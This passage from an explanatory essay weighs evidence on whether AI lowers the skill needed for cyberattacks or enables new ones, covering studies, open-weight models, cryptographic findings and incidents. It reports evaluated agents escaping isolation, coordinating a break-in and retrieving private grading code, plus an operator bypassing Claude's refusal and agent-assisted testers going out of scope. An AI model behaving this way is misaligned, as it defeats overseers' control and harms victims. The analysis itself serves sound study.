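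Nobody was defending the targets, either. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need active defenders, and that AI may be helping defenders too. They conclude that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That seems reasonable for systems nobody is watching, but less certain for a company with a good security team.

### How much do experienced people add?

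A newer experiment gave AI agents to people, though not to novices. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. The researchers chose a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek partly because it didn't often refuse authorised work.

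| | Testers with the agent | Testers without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, on average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The tester with AI had more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, an effect large enough to be highly statistically significant despite the small sample. But a tester without AI got the highest score, which also took into account how severe the findings were.

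Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together made progress that was difficult for either alone. Their evidence about an AI agent working alone is weak because it comes from one run, in which the agent failed to get into the internal network. Seven of the 20 testers with AI also failed to get in, so one failure would be unsurprising even if the testers had added nothing.

The recordings are better evidence that people helped the agent. The agent working alone kept attacking one application, while 12 of the 13 successful testers with AI got in through another. One tester reached the internal network only after rejecting the agent's judgement that it had run out of options, while another accepted a similar judgement and stopped. A novice might find it harder to know when to doubt the agent.

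Evidence from a public contest is less clear about who gains most from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in the same contest, experienced teams gained and less-skilled ones did worse. A team's final rank doesn't measure its skill beforehand, so the lower-ranked teams in the first report may not be the less-skilled teams in the second. Teams also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the contest can't settle who benefits most.

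### When the help reaches people whom developers can't refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, modify it to remove its safeguards and run it themselves. Nor can developers recall it. If AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, how soon it helps people whom developers would refuse therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

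In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The newest estimates are similar:

| Source | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks (July) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks (July) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
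| Epoch AI, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | – | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

The Epoch AI estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on general ability, so this model seems to lag further in hacking. By contrast, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind on general ability but about four months behind in hacking.

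The length of the gap depends on what we count. The earlier Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, three months after Mythos Preview first did. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it succeeded in only one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It built no full exploits for ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models built about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to poorer reliability over long operations than to a lack of security knowledge. An unreliable agent may suit an expert who can step in when it fails, but it's less useful to a novice.

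In February, Opus 4.6 could solve the challenges in RAND's follow-up. In June, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks. If GLM-5.2 can also solve RAND's challenges, people had an agent with that ability and no enforceable restrictions about four months after Opus 4.6. If the gap stays about the same, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027.

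Users may not need to remove the safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.2, delayed releasing the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after releasing it.

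Lee (2026) of Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So an attacker no longer needs a closed model to build exploits quickly and cheaply from patches.

Running such a model takes some money and skill. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned), far too many for an ordinary home computer to run. A novice would have to rent powerful machines or use a hosting company, which might monitor its customers. But the price is low. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

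A lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to use the best closed models first. That is much longer than the 43-day median patching time Verizon reports, but organisations leave many known flaws unfixed for even longer, so some will still be open when the next downloadable model arrives.

### The skills that are still scarce

Unlike criminals, RAND's participants didn't have to choose a victim, avoid the police or collect any money. AI helps more with some of these tasks than with others.

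Choosing targets is probably the easiest task to hand over to AI, because an agent can read about thousands of companies. Careful selection also matters less when attacks are cheaper, as Herley's calculation shows. A novice could attack many companies and accept that most attempts will earn nothing.

Staying hidden is harder, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about half of Irregular's evasion tests. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, testers with AI took 505 actions outside the permitted scope, compared with eight by testers without it. Four people took most of these actions, but 15 of the 20 testers with AI went outside the scope at least once. A criminal has no permitted scope, but an agent that enters extra systems gives defenders more chances to notice it. Criminals also have to hide their identity for years after the attack, and none of these tests measures that.

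An attacker also needs judgement during a long operation. The testers using AI each intervened about 57 times in eight hours, most often to tell the agent what to do next. This judgement may not stay scarce for long, since RAND's agents needed almost no guidance on their simpler challenges. Anthropic has found that the most dangerous misusers of its models differ from the others in letting AI coordinate the attack and change plans without human help.

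Attackers often need money mules to collect the money, and AI can't easily supply them. Cryptocurrency thefts are an exception because the exploit itself can move the money, though the thief still has to spend it without getting caught.

These shortages limit how many more people can complete an attack when AI lowers the skill needed to break in. Imagine 1,000 would-be criminals, of whom 1% can break into a company, 10% can stay hidden and 10% can collect the money. If the skills are independent, the expected number who have all three is 0.1. If AI enables half of the 1,000 to break in, that number rises to five. This is a fiftyfold increase, but the other 995 still can't complete the crime. In reality, people with one of these skills are probably more likely to have the others, so the increase would be smaller.

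But gangs already divide the work, so someone who can only break in could sell the access. An agent that solves only the technical part may be enough for that person.

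## Looking for attacks that no human team had carried out

If AI expands which cyberattacks are possible, there should be attacks that people couldn't have carried out without it. Most of the best candidates so far are in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Experts have attacked the same cryptographic targets for years and published how far they got, so AI results can be compared with human ones. Most hacking tests lack this human baseline.

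### Three tests for a ceiling effect

A result shows a ceiling effect only if it passes three tests:

1. It is new to the field, and not only to the model or its users.
2. Experts couldn't have reached it with ordinary time and money.
3. An attacker could use it in practice against a system that people rely on.

Experts can check the first against the published record, although a government may have made the same discovery in secret. The second is harder to check because it concerns what people would have done without AI. The best evidence is a long record of skilled people failing at the same target. "Ordinary" could reasonably mean what a government might spend on an important target, such as two years' pay for 20 experts, which is $20 million at the $500,000 salary used earlier.

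The third test rules out attacks that work in theory but need more computing power than anyone has, because an attack that nobody can carry out doesn't expand which attacks are possible.

*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check a claimed complete break by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A small speed-up against a strong cipher is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

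### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. Each user publishes a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can factor that number into the two primes can read the user's messages and forge the user's signature. A 1024-bit number has about 309 digits. Newer systems use at least 2048 bits, but some older ones still use 1024.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one makes signatures cheaper to forge and the other makes keys cheaper to factor. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, 2026) adds that the first gets around older protections on signatures, the second concerns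 factoring keys in bulk, and the research took weeks.

Cryptographers have studied RSA since 1977, so finding any new weakness is impressive. Finding two in a few weeks suggests that AI can explore mathematical ideas much faster than people can. But the human experts guided the agents, so we don't know what the agents would have found alone.

The savings also look modest. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs, slightly less than an attacker would gain by waiting for the price of computing to halve twice. It also reports that forging one signature requires four billion queries. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take 46 days, and the target's owner might notice.

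A record from September helps show how much computing it would have taken to factor a 1024-bit key anyway. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), and then factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The previous record had stood for only 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

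Factoring a 1024-bit number would take about 30 times as much computing, or 900 GPU-years, according to the standard formula for how the work grows with the size of the number. At $2 an hour per GPU, that would cost about $16 million. The estimate is rough, partly because the formula ignores memory, but it suggests that an intelligence service could already have afforded to factor a valuable key. If the 3.5-fold saving applied here, the cost would fall to about $4.5 million. More attackers could then afford it, but those who could already spend $16 million would gain little.

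Kovacs reports that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. By the same formula, factoring a 2048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1024-bit key, so reducing the work 3.5-fold makes no practical difference.

### HAWK, AES and lattices

An earlier result comes closer to passing the second test. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working largely on its own, found a weakness in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version of HAWK, this reduced the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction.

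This was a complete break of that version. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Mythos had recovered working keys for two public challenges in a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme.

Developing the attack cost about $100,000 in model use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. People managed the project, gave the model simple prompts and checked its results. The same money would pay our imagined expert for about ten weeks. HAWK's reviewers had probably spent far more than ten weeks in total without finding the weakness.

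But people have made similar discoveries. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for NIST's standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. Researchers had published the idea behind SIKE 11 years earlier. HAWK's two years without a break are weak evidence that people would never have found one. HAWK may also have been easier to break than it seemed, because a second team attacked it by a different mathematical route. However, that team used GPT-5.6.

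A government might have broken the smallest version of HAWK without the new attack. If the new attack took three hours, the old one would have taken about 23,000 years on the same server, or one year on 23,000 servers. The larger versions would have been much harder to break. In any case, nobody was relying on HAWK to protect a real system, so the attack fails the third test.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and this attack works only on a version with seven. No one had improved on the previous best attack since 2013, which is good evidence that the result was hard to find. But the new attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Encrypting them at a trillion messages a second would take more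 than a trillion years.

Anthropic's November result on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's new standards, is even further from practical use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly with lattice size than people had expected. At the sizes in use, though, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards.

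CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will help at the sizes people use. It also asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. Those records would also help with the second test, because we could compare the effort behind a success with what people had already tried.

### The weaknesses that remain secret

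On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm and are keeping their methods secret.

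This discovery could be the first clear ceiling effect. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "new" and "valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His agency also said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use. That is enough to pass the first test, at least judging by the public record.

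People who know the details are also making expensive decisions that suggest the discovery matters, which is better evidence than a press statement. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the US government's most sensitive networks, which it is responsible for protecting, to speed up the same change immediately.

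The discoveries don't show that anyone can carry out an attack today. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called them "a significant threat" in one notice but joined two other agencies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the attack is still too expensive but likely to improve. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so even an attack that is years away could expose data encrypted today.

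Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken. It also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some systems, which suggests that longer RSA keys still help. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "bank accounts are not being drained". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but the article appeared two days before the companies confirmed their findings.

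We know least about the second test. The companies haven't published how much computing the discoveries took or how much their researchers contributed. Two companies finding weaknesses separately suggests neither was merely lucky. It could also mean that the necessary ideas were already in the literature, in which case human experts might soon have found the weaknesses too.

### Why refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't break encryption

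In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, even the best method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed *c* above zero. The AI refuted this by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

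The refutation doesn't show that secret keys are easier to find. We can translate the search for a key into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the translation makes the problem much bigger. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key, so that guessing every key takes 2¹²⁸ attempts. The puzzle also needs variables for the cipher's internal steps, so suppose it has 10,000 variables in total. If a new method took 2 to the power of *n*/log₂*n* steps, where *n* is the number of variables, it would need about 2⁷⁵³ steps, far more than guessing. That running time is invented for the example. The refutation concerns what happens as puzzles grow without limit, and real keys have a fixed size.

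RSA never depended on the hypothesis. Factoring methods that run faster than exponential time have existed for decades, and experts choose key lengths with them in mind. A proof of the hypothesis would not have shown that any cipher was safe either, because the hypothesis concerned only the hardest 3-SAT puzzles, and a cipher is safe only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

The refutation still matters to cryptographers. CIRG mentions that researchers have already used it to design attacks on structured lattices that are slightly faster than exponential. To threaten real systems, such attacks would have to require fewer computing resources than existing ones at the key sizes people use.

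A similar confusion about RSA arose in November, when rumours spread that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. Charles Guillemet, of the cryptocurrency security company Ledger, pointed out that the papers proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long an existing method takes, but didn't make it faster.

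### Original research in Zero Energy

The AI agents in AISI's Zero Energy test carried out working attacks, though only on a simulated network. AISI reported that both successful models did original security research while finding attack routes that nobody had planted.

Research can be original in this sense without being new to the field. Anyone who breaks into a private network has to find a route that its owner didn't intend, and penetration testers do this for a living. If the OpenAI models also found unknown flaws in software that other companies use, those flaws would be new to the field, but people have been finding flaws of this kind for decades.

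Irregular's tests don't show whether these models have surpassed the best human researchers. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's simulations of complete attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed every Elite challenge in FrontierCyber, but that test has no human results for comparison.

Once any affected software is fixed, AISI could reduce the uncertainty by showing the models' discoveries to independent experts and asking how long each would have taken a person to find. Hindsight could make these estimates too low, so timing people on the same tasks would be better evidence.

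### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

AI could also make new attacks possible if agents can work together on a scale that people can't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

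According to OpenAI, five of the agents also built on others' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code. Nobody had organised them to do this. Managing 700 people on one break-in would be slow and expensive, and a person can't read hundreds of colleagues' notes as they arrive.

Still, human operations have been as large. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds espionage operation, which compromised about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. If 700 agents worked around the clock at a human pace, they would do the work of about 2,900 people working 40 hours a week. That is a huge team to use against one company, but a large government could employ that many people.

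The number of agents also doesn't show how many the attack needed. If most of them repeated each other's work, ten might have been enough, and a small human team might have carried out the attack too. Researchers could test this on a simulated network by giving groups of 7, 70 and 700 agents the same total computing budget. If only the largest group succeeded, and a well-funded human team failed, that would be good evidence that coordination among agents makes new attacks possible.

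### Malicious software that adapts to its victim

Ordinary malware follows instructions written in advance. Malware that calls an AI model can get new instructions after it reaches a victim's computer. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported the first case they had seen in a live operation. Russian state hackers had attacked Ukraine with PROMPTSTEAL, a program that used a model to write the commands it ran to collect information.

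This was a new way to build malware, but the theft was familiar. A human operator could have written the same commands, and viruses that change their own code to avoid detection date from about 1990. Google reported more recently that malware written with AI was becoming harder to track and stop, according to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*. In that report's main example, hackers used a model to find an unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool. They used AI to help prepare the attack, which is different from using malware that makes its own decisions inside a victim's network.

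If malware relies on a model hosted by a company, the company can cut off its access. Malware that carries its own model avoids this, but the model has to fit on the infected computer. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than many computers can store. A small model would fit, but it would be worse at planning an attack.

Like tailored scams, adaptive malware would pass the second test most easily in a mass campaign, by making different, useful decisions for more victims than any human workforce could handle.

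### Verdicts

None of these candidates clearly passes all three tests on the published evidence. The secret cryptographic weaknesses are the most likely to do so.

| Candidate | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1024-bit RSA | Within the human frontier, but more expensive before | A rich attacker could probably already have factored a key |
| HAWK | Undecided | Reviewers missed the weakness for two years, but nobody relied on the scheme |
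| Seven-round AES and lattices | Not a ceiling effect so far | Nobody can carry out either attack |
| Secret cryptographic weaknesses | Undecided | The discovery is new, but its cost and practical use are secret |
| Zero Energy | Probably within the human frontier, but more expensive before | People do the same kind of research, though no team has tried this network |
| Hugging Face break-in | Undecided | Similar break-ins are within human reach, but the value of 700 agents working together is unknown |
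| Adaptive malware | Within the human frontier so far | Human operators could have done what the known examples did |

The lack of a clear public example is only moderate evidence that AI has not expanded which attacks are possible. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their most important cryptographic findings secret, and a government that had made a similar discovery would have even more reason to hide it.

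## Checking the claims against real attacks

Real attacks include the victims, defenders and practical obstacles that tests leave out, but they are also the hardest evidence to interpret. In the cases made public by early December 2026, attackers used AI to work faster and with fewer people. No case convincingly shows AI enabling an attack that was impossible without it, but this may be because attackers don't need new methods while the old ones still work.

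### Why field evidence is hard to read

A victim may learn that someone copied files, but seldom whether the commands came from a person or an AI model. Investigators look for clues such as unusual speed or odd features in the attacker's code. Careful attackers leave fewer of these clues, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the known cases. AI can also hide the attacker's identity. CSIS points out that AI-written code and messages lack the personal habits and language mistakes that analysts use to identify a group.

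People can also suspect AI where there isn't any. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, US aviation and several banks around the time the FBI warned about an AI hacking tool. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the tool to the outages.

Many victims stay silent because publicity can embarrass them or help the attacker. Companies that report attacks often have something to sell. Anthropic sells AI models, and Google sells models and security services. Government agencies have interests too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued its November warnings alongside plans to spend £130 million on AI defences. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach the public than dull ones, though none of this makes the reports false.

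Even official figures can change. On 13 November the FBI said that one attack on a backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Six days later, the version of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) read "attempted sign-ins" instead. Attempts can fail, so the attackers could have entered far fewer accounts.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped a spying campaign by a group it attributed to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers deceived Claude about their purpose, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes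 Claude's part as autonomous work under human supervision.

The evidence that the attackers used AI is unusually good because Anthropic runs Claude and could see what they asked it to do. Outsiders can't easily check the 80% to 90% figure, though.

The new part was how much of the work AI did. If people did only 10% to 20% of it, and the AI's share would have taken them a proportional amount of time, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. That would make each attack much cheaper, but it wouldn't expand which attacks are possible, because governments could already spy on this many organisations, as the SolarWinds operation showed.

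CSIS considers another case more typical, in which one capable operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. The AI tools analyzed hundreds of servers and helped refine exploits. Claude refused at first, but the operator got around the refusal and began the live attack within 40 minutes. The operator directed every stage, so the case is better evidence for AI extending a skilled person's abilities than for AI enabling an unskilled person to attack.

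CSIS reports that the security company CrowdStrike expects mid-level groups to gain the most from AI. These groups know enough to check a model's output but have lacked the staff to work at the speed and scale of elite teams.

### The criminals' zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login in a popular tool for administering computers. A criminal group planned to use it against many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a patch.

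Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals had also made errors that probably interfered with the exploit. The case therefore shows that criminals tried to use AI this way, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit, partly because the code contained a made-up severity score and the textbook formatting typical of AI output. Google didn't believe the criminals had used its own Gemini, and the model they used remains unidentified, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026).

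These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. SiliconANGLE calls this the first "confirmed" case, but Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits* quotes Google as saying "we believe" the exploit was developed with AI.

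People have been finding zero-days for decades, so this isn't a ceiling effect either. It could be a skill-floor effect if the group couldn't have built such an exploit before, but we would need to know more about its members to judge that.

### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on its internal systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four weeks later, after POLITICO reported it. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) describes more than ten days of disruption to staff systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. When journalists asked why the Commission hadn't disclosed the attack earlier, its spokesman said publicising defensive measures could make them less effective.

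The spokesman called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool or the attackers. The Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. It had also taken several applications offline as a precaution (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*), so the ten days of disruption are a poor measure of the damage the attackers did.

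The October attack was the first that the EU had reported as involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). But the Commission had already disclosed two other breaches that year and hadn't reported AI use in either, so attackers could apparently get into some of its systems without AI.

An EU official told POLITICO that the people who attacked the European Commission's internal systems had used Artex (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). Artex is a free program that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after criminals abused it, but copies still circulate (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026).

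The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) gives the most detail on how attackers have used Artex. They had been using it since at least August, including against South Korean financial institutions, where they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Artex has no model of its own, and attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models.

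Three hours is fast, but that figure applies to only some intrusions, and the FBI doesn't report how long humans would take on the same targets. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model, took a median of 15.4 hours on AISI's Zero Energy network. If cheap models took less than three, they were probably attacking much weaker defences. Todd adds in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that the intruders often used access that organisations had already granted to get in.

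The FBI also says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. That is plausible, given how well agents did on the challenges in RAND's second study. But state-backed hackers use Artex too, so an attack that uses it isn't evidence that the attacker was a beginner.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described Artex as "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. The term "super intelligence" is misleading because the FBI applies it to Artex's agents, which run on ordinary commercial and downloadable models.

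### What the UK's cyber agency has seen

The NCSC is better placed than most to notice a general change because it is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its assessments combine classified intelligence, which outsiders can't check, with information from industry and academia (NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) explains the method). Its statements in autumn 2026 can look contradictory, mostly because they describe different things.

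In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was the journalist's observation, not an NCSC finding. The article covered a blog post by David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, who expected AI-enabled attacks to grow. He argued that attacking suits AI because an exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal. Defence often has no such signal, and a mistake can break the system being defended.

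On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found.

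On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Tools like Artex worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though future versions might not be. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

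On 1 December, after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. But KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC also warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

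The rise reported on 24 November doesn't necessarily mean that attacks in general had become more common. If the total stays at 1,000 attacks a month but the share involving AI grows from 5% to 25%, AI-assisted attacks rise fivefold, from 50 to 250. CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, which CSIS cites, has the same problem. Better detection of AI use could also raise both counts. The NCSC's evidence would be much stronger if it also included the total number of attacks and the number of victims.

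The "step change" is also consistent with the earlier statement about familiar weaknesses. In November the NCSC was describing what attackers had done, often with cheap, widely available models, whereas its December statement was about what the strongest models had done in a test with their safeguards off.

### The forecast to 2028

The NCSC mostly forecasts more of the same kinds of attack. In May 2025 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. By June 2026 it expected that attackers would use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC's reports in November suggest this had already begun.

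In its November 2026 forecast, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The agency also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

These predictions will be hard to check, because investigators may not be able to tell whether a piece of malware used AI. Even if both come true, they would not show that AI makes new kinds of attacks possible, because criminals have been attacking hospitals and other essential services with ransomware for years.

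The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them. But it says they will have to invest to benefit from that advantage.

### Two readings of "nothing new"

The NCSC's November finding may mean that AI only makes attacks cheaper, faster and easier. If it could do more, some attacker would probably have used it by now. The finding could also mean that attackers haven't needed anything new, because organisations still leave most of the flaws on CISA's KEV list unfixed.

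An attacker might ignore a new method, even a much more reliable one, if an old method costs less per success. In an invented example, an attack on old weaknesses costs $50 per target and works one time in ten, so each success costs $500. A new AI-developed method costs $5,000 per target and works nine times in ten, so each success costs about $5,560.

Now suppose defenders fix so many of the old weaknesses that only one attempt in 200 works. Each success then costs $10,000, which is more than the new method costs. A criminal who earns $2,000 per victim will give up because neither method would be profitable, but one who expects $1 million from a bank will switch to the new method. If AI can produce new methods, they should appear first in attacks on valuable, well-defended targets. The attackers who choose such targets are often the best at hiding, and their victims may never announce the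 attack.

Some evidence supports the second reading. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. The best-known case was the Hugging Face break-in. Martin's September article says that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Some of these companies' models can find unknown flaws, so even a capable attacker, human or AI, may use an easier method. The NCSC also says that even state-backed hackers often use flaws that already have patches.

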